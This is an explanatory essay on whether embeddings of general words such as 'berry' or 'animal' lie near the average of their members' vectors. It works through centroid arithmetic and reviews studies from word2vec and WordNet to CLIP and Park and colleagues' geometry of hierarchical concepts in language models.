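# Do the embeddings of general concepts lie near the average of their more specific members?

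## What the claim says and how an average of vectors behaves

An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a machine-learning model uses to represent a word, a sentence or an image. Models learn these numbers from large collections of data. Words with related meanings usually end up with similar vectors, so search engines and classifiers can use closeness between vectors to estimate closeness in meaning. Some researchers think that embeddings also capture generality, with the vector for a general concept lying near the average of the vectors for the more specific concepts under it. *Hierarchical Reasoning with Distributed Vector Representations* (Kommers, Ustun and colleagues, 2015) gives the example that adding the vectors for "strawberry", "blackberry" and "raspberry" and rescaling the sum to length one produces a vector similar to the one for "berry".

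Linguists call "berry" a hypernym of "strawberry", and "strawberry" a hyponym of "berry". Psychologists speak of superordinate and subordinate concepts. We use the plainer words "category" and "member" here.

### Embeddings, cosines and WordNet

Word2vec, a program that Google researchers released in 2013, trains a small neural network to predict which words appear near which others in text, and keeps some of the network's internal weights as word vectors. Every entry in the vocabulary gets one vector, however many senses the word has. The number of values in each vector varies between studies. Kommers and colleagues trained vectors of 200 numbers on a billion bytes of Wikipedia, while *Instantiation* (Gupta, Boleda and Padó, 2018) used vectors of 1,000 numbers trained on 100 billion words of news.

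A sentence encoder gives one embedding to a whole phrase or sentence, which lets a researcher compare "berry" with "a small soft fruit". Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, compared two common ways to get this embedding from four general-purpose models: averaging the vectors of all the words and word pieces in the sentence, and taking the vector of a special marker that stands for the whole sentence. In two of the models, DeBERTa and Electra, the two embeddings of the same sentence were almost at right angles to each other, yet did about equally well on a large set of linguistic tests. "The embedding of a sentence" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies the model and method.

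Large language models also store an unembedding vector, g(y), for each token y (a token is a word or a piece of one). To choose its next output, a model condenses the text so far into one vector, l, and compares it with these unembedding vectors. The probability of token y is proportional to exp(l · g(y)), in the notation of *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024). Much of the recent work on categories uses unembedding vectors, but only a concept that is a single token has one, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out. "Babe Ruth" does not have one, and whether "blackberry" does depends on how the model's vocabulary splits English words.

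The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals their dot product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) divided by both their lengths. Whatever the lengths, the result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at a right angle. Nastase and Merlo cite earlier findings that many language models place most words in a narrow cone, where even unrelated words have high cosines. A cosine is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline.

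Testing a claim about categories also requires a list of what belongs to what, and most researchers take theirs from WordNet, a hand-built database begun at Princeton in 1985. Miller (1995) explains in *WordNet* that it groups English words into sets of synonyms, one set per concept, and links the sets by relations such as "is a kind of". These links can be chained, so if a sugar maple is a kind of maple, a maple is a kind of tree and a tree is a kind of plant, then a sugar maple is a kind of plant. The nouns form a hierarchy because a concept usually has only one direct hypernym, the more general concept immediately above it. The hierarchy isn't a perfect tree, since WordNet places "bass" under singer, voice, melody, pitch and instrument, as Emerson (2020) notes in *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?*. Princeton has stopped developing the database, but volunteers maintain a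 successor, Open English Wordnet (2025), whose latest edition came out on 31 December 2025.

WordNet is a convenient but imperfect guide to a concept's members. In 1995 about 17 percent of its words had more than one sense, while word2vec gives each word a single vector for all its senses. WordNet also lists members that few people would think of. Kommers and colleagues found schizocarp, pyxis and drupe under "fruit", and an average that includes the vectors of such rare words may differ a good deal from an average over apples and pears. Some members are also individuals, as Marie Curie is an instance of a scientist, whereas a strawberry is a kind of berry. WordNet marks the two relations differently, and Gupta and colleagues studied only instances. Their figures appear below because they are unusually complete, but they concern named people and places.

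### Which vector stands for the category?

Three different vectors are called "the vector for berry", and much of the disagreement in this field comes from confusing them.

The name embedding is the vector of the word "berry" itself. A word2vec model learns it from the contexts in which "berry" occurs, not by averaging the vectors of members such as "strawberry". Whether it lies near their average is therefore an empirical question.

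The member centroid is the average of the members' vectors, number by number. Researchers often use it as a working definition of a category. *Examining the Limits of Word2Vec with Toki Pona* (2026), a study of a constructed language with a tiny vocabulary, sorts 108 words into 27 categories based on WordNet's and represents each category by the average of its words' vectors, each first rescaled to length one. This is reasonable, but it cannot show that a model places general concepts at averages, because the researcher chose the average to represent the category. Nor can the closeness of members to their own centroid show this. Gupta and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.55 between members and their centroid, and noted that a high value is expected from the definition of a centroid.

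Researchers estimate a fitted concept vector from a concept's members so that it distinguishes them from other words. Park and colleagues start from the mean of the members' unembedding vectors and multiply it by the inverse of the members' covariance matrix, which records how much the members vary in each direction. This gives less weight to directions in which the members differ and more to those in which they agree. They then choose the vector's length so that projecting the average member onto it gives the vector itself. This last property holds for any list of words, so a fitted vector has to be tested on words that weren't used to fit it. Park and colleagues therefore projected held-out members and random words onto their vectors. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) considers five estimation methods, including linear discriminant analysis, which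 looks for directions along which classes are far apart compared with the spread within each class.

In word2vec, the vector of a category's name can be far from what its members' vectors have in common. *Analyzing Structures in the Semantic Vector Space* (2019) computed a vector for the common part of the twelve month names and subtracted it from the vector of "months". The words nearest to the remainder were "months", "weeks", "years", "days" and "decades". "Months" covers January and February, but it is also a unit of time, and its vector reflects this second role while the vectors of the month names do not. The same study reports that the cosine between a category's word and its members is often very small.

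So the claim is empirical only if the general concept is represented by the embedding of its name. A member centroid or a fitted vector may still be useful, for example for classification or as evidence about how the members are arranged.

### How close is "near"?

If the question is about the name, "near the average" can still mean that the name lies at the centroid, with a distance close to zero. It can also mean that the name points in the same direction as the centroid, with a cosine close to 1, whatever their lengths. Or it can mean that the name ranks closer to the centroid than other words do, which is possible even with a mediocre cosine. A name exactly at the centroid would also point in the same direction, and no other word could have a higher cosine. But a name can point in the same direction without lying at the centroid, and it can have the highest cosine without pointing in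 the same direction.

Kommers and colleagues tested a lenient form of the claim about rank. They counted a trial as correct if the category's word was among the M words nearest to the sum of its members' vectors, with M as high as ten. "Berry" could therefore pass the test without being the word nearest to the sum of the berries, and even the nearest word may not lie at their average.

### The arithmetic of a centroid

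Elementary algebra shows what each version of the claim requires. Let m₁, …, mₙ be the vectors of n members, each rescaled to length one, and let c be their centroid. Let v be the name embedding, also of length one. Let a be the average cosine between v and the members, and let s be the average cosine between pairs of different members.

For vectors of length one the cosine is just the dot product, and the dot product of v with an average is the average of its dot products, which is a. Dividing by the length of c, written |c|, gives the cosine between the name and the centroid:

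cos(v, c) = a / |c|

The length of c follows from multiplying c by itself. This produces n² dot products, divided by n². In n of them a member meets itself, and the product is 1. The other n(n − 1) have an average of s. Hence

|c|² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)s

If ten members have an average pairwise cosine of 0.4, the squared length of their centroid is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, so its length is about 0.68. If the name's average cosine to the members is 0.5, its cosine to the centroid is 0.5 / 0.68, or about 0.74. The name is only moderately close to any given member but looks strikingly close to their average, because averaging cancels much of what distinguishes the members from one another and so shortens the centroid.

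The divisor |c| is the same for every word in the vocabulary, so ranking words by their cosine to the centroid is the same as ranking them by their average cosine to the members. If "berry" is nearest to the centroid of the berries, then it is, on average, more similar to the individual berries than any other word is. That may be interesting, but it doesn't require the model to have a special mechanism for computing averages. The members complicate any such ranking because each of them is part of the average.

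Because the divisor is common to all words, averaging also raises the cosines of unrelated words. In the case above, every cosine rises by a factor of about 1.47, so an unrelated word with an average cosine of 0.1 to the members has a cosine of about 0.15 to their centroid. The factor depends on the category. With s at 0.4 and a at 0.5, the cosine to the centroid is 0.65 for three members and 0.78 for a hundred. With ten members, raising s to 0.6 lowers it to 0.625. Raw cosines to centroids are therefore a poor basis for comparing small categories with large ones, or loose categories with tight ones.

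Gupta and colleagues published all the averages that these formulas connect, and their results fit the formulas. Their 5,469 pairs of an individual and its category cover 577 categories, or about 9.5 individuals each, and the average cosine between individuals in the same category is 0.22. With these values, the formula for a centroid's length gives 0.55. For vectors of length one, this length equals the average cosine between the individuals and their centroid, which they also report as 0.55. The average cosine between an individual and its category's name was 0.16. Dividing this by 0.55 gives 0.29, which matches the average cosine they report between names and centroids. The agreement is a little lucky, since the categories vary in size and an average of ratios need not equal a ratio of averages.

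They took the rise from 0.16 to 0.29 as a sign that centroids represent categories well. This is weak evidence, because dividing by 0.55 would have raised the cosine of any word by the same proportion. The average cosine between individuals and the names of other categories also roughly doubled, from 0.04 to 0.08, when centroids replaced the individuals. The gap between 0.29 and 0.08 is better evidence, because it shows that names are closer to their own centroids than to those of other categories. Even so, a cosine of 0.29 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so a name and its centroid still point in very different directions.

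Distances obey a matching rule, and this one holds for vectors of any length:

average of |v − mᵢ|² = |v − c|² + average of |mᵢ − c|²

The average squared distance from a point v to the members equals its squared distance to the centroid plus the members' spread, which is their average squared distance from the centroid. The spread does not depend on v, so ranking words by distance to the centroid is the same as ranking them by average squared distance to the members. In the ten-member case, where the name and the members all have length one, the average squared distance from the name to the members is 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The spread is 1 − 0.46 = 0.54, which leaves 0.46 for the squared distance to the centroid. The name is therefore about 0.68 away from the centroid, even though their cosine is as high as 0.74.

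The strict version of the claim cannot hold for vectors of length one unless all the members coincide, because the centroid of distinct members is always shorter than they are. In the ten-member case, no vector of length one can be closer to the centroid than 0.32. A name could lie exactly at the centroid only if researchers left the vectors at their original lengths. To point in the same direction as the centroid, the name would need an average cosine of 0.68 with the members, which have a cosine of only 0.4 with one another. It would be the nearest word to the centroid as long as no other word had an average cosine above 0.5 with the members.

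Rescaling the members to the same length before averaging can change the direction of the average, because longer vectors otherwise count for more. Ranking vectors by their cosine with the raw average gives the same order as ranking them by the average of their cosines with the members, weighted by the members' lengths. Using the sum instead of the average, or rescaling the result afterwards as Kommers and colleagues did, doesn't change the cosine.

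### Four views of the relation

Researchers hold roughly four views on how general concepts relate to specific ones in these spaces. Kommers and colleagues argue that a category's name lies near the average of its members, near enough for simple addition to recover it. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, hold that a general concept is a direction its members share, and that the differences among those members are at right angles to it. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that something close to this geometry exists but attribute it to which words tend to appear near each other in text. The fourth view is that a single point is the wrong kind of object to represent generality. Emerson finds it unclear what would make one vector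 more general than another, and discusses regions of space and classifiers as alternatives. *ExpertLens* (2025) compared the internal features that a language model associates with different concepts, and found "vehicle" more weakly associated with its members than "motorcycle" is with "bicycle".

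## The view that a category's name lies near the average of its members

The idea that a category has a centre is older than word embeddings. Many philosophers and psychologists used to treat a category as the set of things that meet certain defining conditions, so that every member belongs to it equally. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues argued that everyday categories have better and worse members. A chair, for example, is a clearer case of furniture than a radio. Psychologists call the clearest cases prototypes. In some laboratory studies of the time, experimenters built categories of dot patterns or artificial faces so that each category's prototype was roughly the average of its members.

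### Prototypes and family resemblance

Natural categories don't come with a ready-made prototype, so Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for what makes some members more typical than others. They asked 400 students to list the attributes of 120 things, twenty from each of six categories, including fruit, vehicles and clothing. Four categories had only one attribute that applied to all twenty members, and the other two had none. The one for fruit, "you eat it", also applies to bread. Most of the attributes that linked members belonged to only some of them. Rosch and Mervis called this pattern family resemblance, a term they took from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein.

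They then gave each attribute a score equal to the number of members that had it, and gave each member the sum of its attributes' scores. This amounts to comparing each member with the category's centroid. If a row of ones and zeros records which attributes a member has, the member's score is twenty times the dot product of its row with the average of all twenty rows. The ranking by this score correlated with other people's ratings of how typical each member was, at 0.84 to 0.94 depending on the category.

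In a related study, fifteen people for each of five categories rated the similarity of every pair drawn from the category's name and twenty of its members. A scaling program turned the ratings into positions in space, with similar items close together, and the name and the most typical members were nearest the middle. Of the psychological findings, this is the closest to the claim about embeddings. But a person who compares "fruit" with "apple" already knows that apples are fruit, whereas a word2vec model learns only from the text surrounding each word. The name's central position also did not distinguish it from the most typical members.

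Rosch (1978), in *Principles of Categorization*, compared centrality in a category to the mean and the mode, and noted that typical members tend to have average values on measurable attributes such as size. Rosch also warned against treating a prototype as a single thing in the mind, and called the word "a convenient grammatical fiction" for people's judgments of typicality. When researchers overlaid the outlines of several objects and drew the average shape, people could recognise an averaged chair or car, but not an average of different kinds of furniture or vehicle. If embeddings behave similarly, the average of the members' embeddings should represent "chair" better than "furniture".

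### Adding up the members' vectors

Kommers and colleagues made the best-known attempt to show that adding the vectors of a category's members recovers the category's name. They compared word2vec with DVRS, a system for learning word vectors built for Sigma, a computer model of human cognition, and trained both on the same Wikipedia text. A trial counted as correct if the category's name was among the M words nearest to the sum of N members' vectors.

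The members came from three sources. The first was the McRae norms, a dataset in which 725 people described 541 everyday concepts, often by naming a category the thing belongs to. The second was WordNet, from which the researchers took the members of 147 categories they chose. The third was a collection of 58 sets of eight words, which the researchers picked expecting DVRS to succeed on them. They judged its answers on these sets leniently, accepting any word for something the eight had in common. For a set of Californian cities, "city", "California" and "Californian" would all have counted as correct.

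| Source of members | Members added (N) | DVRS, M = 1 | DVRS, M = 10 | word2vec, M = 1 | word2vec, M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae norms | 3 | 10.8% | 32.3% | – | – |
| McRae norms | 10 | 23.5% | 44.1% | 2.9% | 14.7% |
| McRae norms | all | 23.1% | – | 7.7% | – |
| WordNet | 5 | 20.2% | 46.2% | – | – |
| WordNet | 10 | 23.2% | 50.0% | 12.2% | 35.4% |
| Hand-picked | 8 | 48.3% | 86.2% | 10.3% | 62.1% |

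A word drawn at random from a vocabulary of many thousands would almost never pass this test, so the sums carry information about the category. With ten members and ten guesses, DVRS found the name in about half of the trials. With one guess, it succeeded in fewer than a quarter, and word2vec in far fewer. The 2.9 percent in the table is a single success in 34 trials, nine of which used sets of animals. The authors describe the hand-picked results as an upper bound, and even there word2vec put a suitable word first in only 6 of 58 cases. They could not explain why DVRS did so much better on the McRae norms. Whatever the reason, how close a name comes to the sum of its members depends on the training method as well as the meanings of the words.

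When the systems failed completely, they often returned another member instead of the category. For example, the sum of "north", "west", "northwest" and other compass points was closest to "southeastern", not to "directions". This happens easily because the word nearest to the sum is the one with the highest average cosine to the members in it. That average is a for the category's name and about s, the average cosine between two members, for a member left out of the sum. So the name will usually be closer to the sum than the left-out members are only if a is greater than s, meaning that the members resemble the name more than one another.

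A category's name does sometimes lie near the average of its members. In *Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors* (2018), the word nearest to the average of a set of fruit vectors was "fruit". The paper reports one suggested reason, that "fruit" is associated with every fruit, while only some fruits are associated with each other. In the word2vec vectors that Gupta and colleagues studied, by contrast, a was 0.16 and s was 0.22. They concluded that the individuals in a category form a region of the space and that the category's name typically lies outside it. "Patriarch" and "geneticist" were more similar to individuals from other categories than to patriarchs and geneticists. The names of people and places may behave differently from words such as "strawberry", but a gap of this kind between a and s would produce the errors that Kommers and colleagues saw.

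Their fourth experiment tested whether general words have more close neighbours than specific ones. Using DVRS, they counted the words whose cosine with the category's name was at least 0.7, and compared this with the average count for three randomly chosen members. The name had more neighbours in 35 (89.7 percent) of 39 categories that DVRS had identified correctly in the WordNet experiment, and in 26 (66.7 percent) of 39 that it had failed to identify. They had expected about half in the second group, and concluded that some information about the hierarchy is present even where addition fails to recover the name.

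They also gave a simpler explanation, that "philosopher" may have more neighbours than "Aristotle" merely because it is the more frequent word. Their other proposal was that a general concept acts somewhat like a hyperplane, a flat surface on which its members lie. In their three-dimensional illustration, Plato and Descartes lie at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), "philosopher" lies at (1, 1, 0), and Homer Simpson lies outside the plane that contains the other three. But any two vectors lie in a plane with their sum. They therefore assumed in this illustration that the name is the sum of its members, which is what needs explaining.

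### Why averaging might recover a category

There is a better explanation of why addition works as often as it does. Suppose that each member's vector is a shared part u plus a part dᵢ that is peculiar to that member:

mᵢ = u + dᵢ

The average of the n members is then the shared part, u, plus the average of the parts peculiar to each member. If these peculiar parts all have length r and are at right angles to u and to one another, their average has a squared length of r²/n. It therefore shrinks as the number of members grows, while u keeps its full length.

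If members have length one and an average pairwise cosine of 0.4, as in the earlier example, the squared length of u is 0.4 and that of each peculiar part is 0.6. A single member then has a cosine of 0.63 with u, the average of three members has 0.82, the average of ten has 0.93 and the average of a hundred has 0.99. So even a small set of members can give a good estimate of what they share.

The claim would follow if the name's embedding consisted only of this shared part, but a name usually has peculiarities of its own. "Months", for example, is also used as a unit of time. Suppose the name has a cosine of 0.7 with u and the rest of its vector is unrelated to the members. Its cosine with the average of ten members is then 0.65. Averaging more members gives a better estimate of what they share, but it can never raise the cosine above 0.7 because the rest of the name's vector remains unrelated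 to them.

Kommers and colleagues' results loosely fit this account. With ten guesses, DVRS improved from 32.3 to 44.1 percent on the McRae norms when the number of members rose from three to ten, and from 46.2 to 50.0 percent on WordNet when it rose from five to ten. The comparison is rough because the larger trials could include only categories with at least ten members.

Averaging cancels the members' peculiarities only when they are unrelated. If eight of ten animals are mammals, the average keeps whatever distinguishes mammals from other animals at eight-tenths of its strength, and so shifts towards "mammal". This helps with categories held together by family resemblance, since an attribute that most members share survives even if a few lack it. But it also makes the result depend on which members the researcher includes.

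Tehenan (2025), in *Semantic Geometry of Sentence Embeddings*, gives a statistical argument for averaging. If the embeddings of all sentences that share a feature scatter evenly around one direction, their average, rescaled to length one, is the maximum-likelihood estimate of that direction. This is a good reason to use the average to estimate what members share, but it doesn't show where the embedding of the category's name lies. Some methods assume that a parent concept's embedding is roughly the mean of its children's, including the one in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (2026).

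### What an average vector predicts about contexts

The cancellation argument treats vectors as arrows. Word2vec also uses them to predict contexts, and here averaging has a less obvious effect. In the basic form of the model, the probability that a context word x appears near a member mᵢ is

p(x | mᵢ) = exp(mᵢ · x) / Zᵢ

where x also stands for the vector of the context word, and Zᵢ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now put the centroid c in place of mᵢ. The dot product c · x is the average of the members' dot products, and the exponential of an average is a product of roots. Hence

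p(x | c) ∝ [p(x | m₁) × p(x | m₂) × … × p(x | mₙ)]^(1/n)

The constants Zᵢ don't depend on x, so they cancel when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The average vector therefore gives each context a probability proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities its members give it. A context gets a high probability only if no member makes it very unlikely.

*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), an early paper on word2vec, makes the same observation about sums, which multiply the probabilities without taking the root, and compares the result to a logical AND. For example, if "Volga River" often appears in sentences with "Russian" and "river", the sum of the vectors for those two words will be close to the vector for "Volga River", because both words make the same contexts likely. *Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (2021)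 also describes addition as similar to AND, and treats OR as a separate operation that can be computed from embeddings.

A category resembles an OR more than an AND, since a pet animal may be a dog or a cat but is never both. If writers used "animal" in place of "dog" and "cat" equally often, the contexts of "animal" would follow the ordinary arithmetic mean of the two sets of probabilities. The difference shows up in a small example with invented numbers:

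| Context | dog | cat | Average vector (geometric mean) | "Animal" used for both (arithmetic mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pet | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.358 | 0.300 |
| bark | 0.200 | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.101 |
| meow | 0.002 | 0.200 | 0.024 | 0.101 |
| other | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.594 | 0.498 |

For "bark", the geometric mean of 0.200 and 0.002 is 0.020, which becomes 0.024 after rescaling. The arithmetic mean is 0.101, more than four times as high. The average vector gives extra weight to "pet", which dogs and cats share, and nearly eliminates barking and meowing. A word that people used for both animals would keep all three contexts.

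How much this matters depends on how different the members are. If one member makes a context twice as likely as another does, the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is only 6 percent above the geometric mean. If the probabilities differ by a factor of a hundred, as they do for barking, the arithmetic mean is about five times the geometric mean before rescaling. Strawberries and raspberries appear in much the same sentences, so the two means should nearly agree for them, but they should differ more for dogs and eels.

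Linguists have a related idea, the distributional inclusion hypothesis. In the version that Kommers and colleagues quote, many of the typical contexts of a narrower term also occur with the broader one. That fits the arithmetic mean, under which "animal" inherits barking from "dog". But when they discuss their own results, they read the hypothesis the other way, as saying that members include the features of their category, which is closer to what an average vector does.

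A general word's vector may still lie near the average of its members' vectors. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) studied words with several senses, such as "tie", which can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. Under a simplified model of how text arises, they proved that such a word's vector is approximately the average of the vectors its senses would have had as separate words, weighted by how often each sense occurs. In their model, a word's vector is a fixed linear transformation of the average of the vectors around it. Merging two words pools their contexts, so the average over the pool is a weighted average of the two original averages, and a linear transformation preserves this relation.

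They also tested the prediction with real text. They picked random pairs of words, replaced every occurrence of both words in each pair with a single new token, and compared the token's learned vector with the predicted average. With GloVe, an alternative to word2vec, the average cosine was 0.91 for ten pairs and for a thousand pairs, and 0.77 for 30,000 pairs. A second method gave 0.90, 0.72 and 0.75 for the same numbers of pairs. So training on pooled contexts can produce a vector that points in nearly the same direction as the average, even though the average doesn't reproduce the pooled contexts exactly.

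A category's name should lie near the average of its members if people use it in place of them, with common members such as "dog" given more weight than rare ones such as "ocelot". Ordinary writing only partly meets this condition. People write "animal" when the species is unknown or unimportant, and in phrases such as "animal rights" where no single species would do. Rosch reports that typical members can replace a category's name more easily than untypical ones can. In a sentence about birds twittering on telephone wires, "sparrows" can replace "birds", but "turkeys" would be ludicrous. The contexts of "bird" are therefore probably closer to those of "sparrow" than to an even mixture over all birds.

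### Image captions and sentence encoders

Image captions meet the condition better. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together to give an image and its caption similar embeddings and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, point out that a photograph of a labrador may be captioned "labrador", "dog" or "animal". "Dog" therefore accompanies photographs of many breeds, and training pulls its text embedding towards the average of those photographs' embeddings.

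They solved a simplified version of this training problem exactly. In the solution, the text embedding of a concept is proportional to the average of the images with that caption, minus some multiple of the average of all images. If the photographs captioned "dog" cover every breed equally, and if "dog" is as common a caption as each breed name, their formula implies that the text embedding of "dog" lies exactly at the average of the breeds' text embeddings, apart from sampling noise.

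The result depends on strong simplifications. Nguyen and colleagues hold the image embeddings fixed, assume that the typical image of a category is the average of the typical images of its lowest-level members, and replace CLIP's requirement that vectors have unit length with a penalty on length. Real captions are also far from evenly distributed.

On real CLIP models, the researchers measured a weaker property, whether a category is closer to everything below it in WordNet than to concepts on other branches. For image embeddings in one trained model, an average of about 3 percent of the concepts on other branches violated this property, compared with 33 percent after the researchers shuffled the hierarchy. Text embeddings violated it often before training and seldom afterwards. In synthetic data, violations rose substantially when the researchers shuffled which images went with the general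 captions but kept the frequency of each caption, which supports their explanation of how a hierarchy gets into the text embeddings. But a category's name can have this property and still be far from the average of its members.

Most of the evidence about sentence encoders trained only on text is indirect. Chen (2025), in *ROBIN, A TYPE OF CAT*, tested seven text-only models and the text encoders of five CLIP-like models with phrases of the form "q, a type of p". The text-only encoders were generally better at recognising true pairs such as robin and bird. But Chen argues that the CLIP-like models are better at telling a term's category from another member of that category, the same confusion that affected the sums of Kommers and colleagues. These tests only covered pairs, and a model can do well on them whether or not it places "bird" near the average of the birds.

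Tehenan ran a more direct test on four widely used sentence encoders, using a template whose subject was either a WordNet category or one of its members, as in "The dog is running" and "The corgi is running". Tehenan measured how often the category's sentence was closest to the centroid of its group. The encoders scored between 62.5 and 100 percent for mammals, food and plants, but between 25 and 37.5 percent for "cognition".

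These are the most favourable figures for the claim in any text-only model, at least for concrete things, but they rest on little data. Every score is a multiple of 12.5 percent, which suggests that each is based on only eight cases. With six successes out of eight, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 97 percent. Tehenan also reports that the centroid ranked consistently among the closest 5 percent of embeddings but rarely among the closest 0.5 percent. The category's sentence wasn't always central either. In the largest English model of the four, "dog" did not stand out as the centre of the sentences about dog breeds.

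If averages explained a whole hierarchy, with "mammal" the average of the mammals and "animal" the average of mammals, birds, fish and so on, a sentence about a corgi should usually be closer to one about a mammal than to one about an animal. Tehenan tested this over three levels of WordNet and found the expected order in 54 to 74 percent of cases, depending on the model, category and level. "Animal" was often more similar to the specific words than "mammal" was, which Tehenan attributes to how often the words occur together.

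## The view that a general concept is a direction its members share

When averaging the members' vectors works, it does so because their differences cancel and what they have in common remains. Another view treats the general concept as this common part itself. Park and colleagues take this view for the output layer of large language models. They represent "animal" as a direction along which every animal word has the same projection, so mammals don't differ from birds along it. This direction is distinct from both the vector of the word "animal" and the average of the animals' vectors.

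### What adding "animal" should change

Park and colleagues start from the model's output instead of from similarity between words. Because the probability of token y is proportional to exp(l · g(y)), adding a vector p to l, the model's vector for the text so far, changes the logarithm of the odds of token y₁ against token y₀ by

p · (g(y₁) − g(y₀))

and this change is the same for every text. If p represents "animal", adding it should make animal words more likely. It should also leave alone anything that can vary independently of the concept, as the language of a sentence can vary independently of the sex of the person it describes. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable.

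For concepts in a hierarchy, they also require that adding p not change the relative odds of the concepts below "animal". If adding p made mammals more likely relative to birds, p would represent a blend of "animal" and "mammal".

Under this requirement, adding p must leave the odds between "dog" and "cat" unchanged, because both are animals. By the formula above, p then has the same dot product with "dog" as with "cat", and likewise with every other animal word. The same argument applies to any two words that don't name animals. The dot product therefore has only two possible values, one for animal words and a lower one for all other words, and a suitable choice of origin makes the lower one zero. In this idealised picture, a cat is exactly as much an animal as a dog is, so p can't represent the better and worse members that Rosch described. Park and colleagues expect the dot products in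 trained models to scatter around the two values, by much less than the gap between them.

So far only the direction of p matters. Park and colleagues fix its length by requiring that

p · g(y) = |p|² for animal words, and 0 for all others

With this length, projecting any animal word onto p gives p. The animal words lie on one flat surface at right angles to p, and p runs from the origin to the nearest point of that surface.

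### Right angles depend on the coordinates

A model's probabilities depend only on the dot products l · g(y). If a researcher multiplies every unembedding vector g(y) by an invertible matrix, and every l by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, these products stay the same, but the angles between the unembedding vectors can change a great deal. The model's behavior therefore doesn't determine which of its concepts are at right angles, and anyone who claims that two concepts are has to say in which coordinates.

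Park and colleagues want coordinates in which causally separable concepts are at right angles. They estimate these coordinates by whitening: they subtract the average unembedding vector of the vocabulary, then apply a linear transformation that gives the vectors a variance of 1 in every direction. From here on, g(y) means the whitened vector. When they centred Gemma's vectors without whitening them, they no longer found the right angles that their theory predicts.

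### Parents, children and refinements

Let p now be the vector for a parent concept such as "animal", and q the vector for a child concept such as "mammal". The main theorem is that p is at right angles to q − p. The child is then the parent plus a refinement r:

q = p + r, with r at right angles to p

This is plausible because every mammal is an animal, so every mammal word has a dot product of |p|² with p, and so does any average of mammal words. If q is such an average, then p · q = |p|², so p · (q − p) = 0. Park and colleagues prove it without assuming that q is an average. They show that q − p represents the contrast between mammals and other animals. This contrast lies below "animal", so adding p must not affect it, and in their coordinates that makes p and q − p perpendicular.

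Other right angles follow. The difference between "bird" and "mammal" is perpendicular both to "animal" and to the difference between "animal" and "plant". The step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the step from "mammal" to "dog".

By Pythagoras's theorem, |q|² = |p|² + |r|², so vectors get longer as concepts get more specific. If "organism" has length 1 and each step down adds a refinement of length 1, then "animal" has length 1.41, "mammal" 1.73 and "dog" 2. The cosine between a parent and its child is |p|/|q|, which is 0.87 for "mammal" and "dog". Between "organism" and "dog" it is 0.5. A cosine is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which of two concepts is more general. When two concepts are nested, the more general one has the shorter vector, and their dot product equals that vector's squared length.

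The theory also covers sets of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish. Park and colleagues represent the whole set by the smallest convex shape that contains the vectors of its elements. They prove that if the model can assign any probabilities to the alternatives, this shape is a simplex, which is a triangle for three alternatives, a tetrahedron for four, and so on. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on a single line, no movement along that line could make fish more likely without also changing the odds between mammal and bird. In a triangle, there is always a direction that points towards the fish corner and is perpendicular to the opposite side, so moving that way can make fish more likely and leave those odds unchanged. The triangle is also perpendicular to the vector for animal.

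### Where this puts the centroid

The theory says nothing directly about averages, but what it implies for them is easy to work out. If a parent p has n children with refinements r₁, …, rₙ, the centroid of the children is

c = p + r̄

where r̄ is the average of the refinements. Each refinement is perpendicular to p, so r̄ is too, and projecting the centroid onto p always gives exactly p. But the centroid coincides with p only if the refinements cancel.

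Suppose there are four children, each with a refinement as long as the parent, and that the four refinements are at right angles to one another. Taking |p| as 1, each child has length √2 and a cosine of 0.71 with the parent. The average refinement has a squared length of 1/4, so the centroid has length √1.25, or 1.12, and its cosine with the parent is 0.89. It is still half the parent's length away from the parent. Other arrangements of the four refinements give other results:

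| How the four refinements relate | Cosine of each child with the parent | Cosine of the centroid with the parent | Distance from the centroid to the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| They cancel, like arrows to the corners of a regular tetrahedron | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0 |
| They are at right angles | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Each pair has a cosine of 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| They are identical | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

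If the refinements are at right angles to each other, the centroid's cosine with the parent rises to 0.95 for ten children. If each pair of refinements has a cosine of 0.5, as might happen with a list of animals that contains only mammals, the centroid's cosine with the parent stays below 0.82 however many children there are.

This view uses the earlier decomposition into a shared part and peculiar parts, but treats the shared part as the concept. The two views therefore largely agree that the centroid should point roughly towards what the members share, but they differ about the concept's name. Park and colleagues' theory gives the word "animal" no special place. If it counts as an animal word, it lies on the same flat surface as "dog" and "cat", with a refinement of its own. Suppose that in the four-child example this refinement is as long as the others and perpendicular to them. The name's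 cosine with the centroid is then 0.63, while each child's is 0.79, partly because each child is included in the average. A model could therefore have the geometry that Park and colleagues describe and still fail the tests that Kommers and colleagues ran on names.

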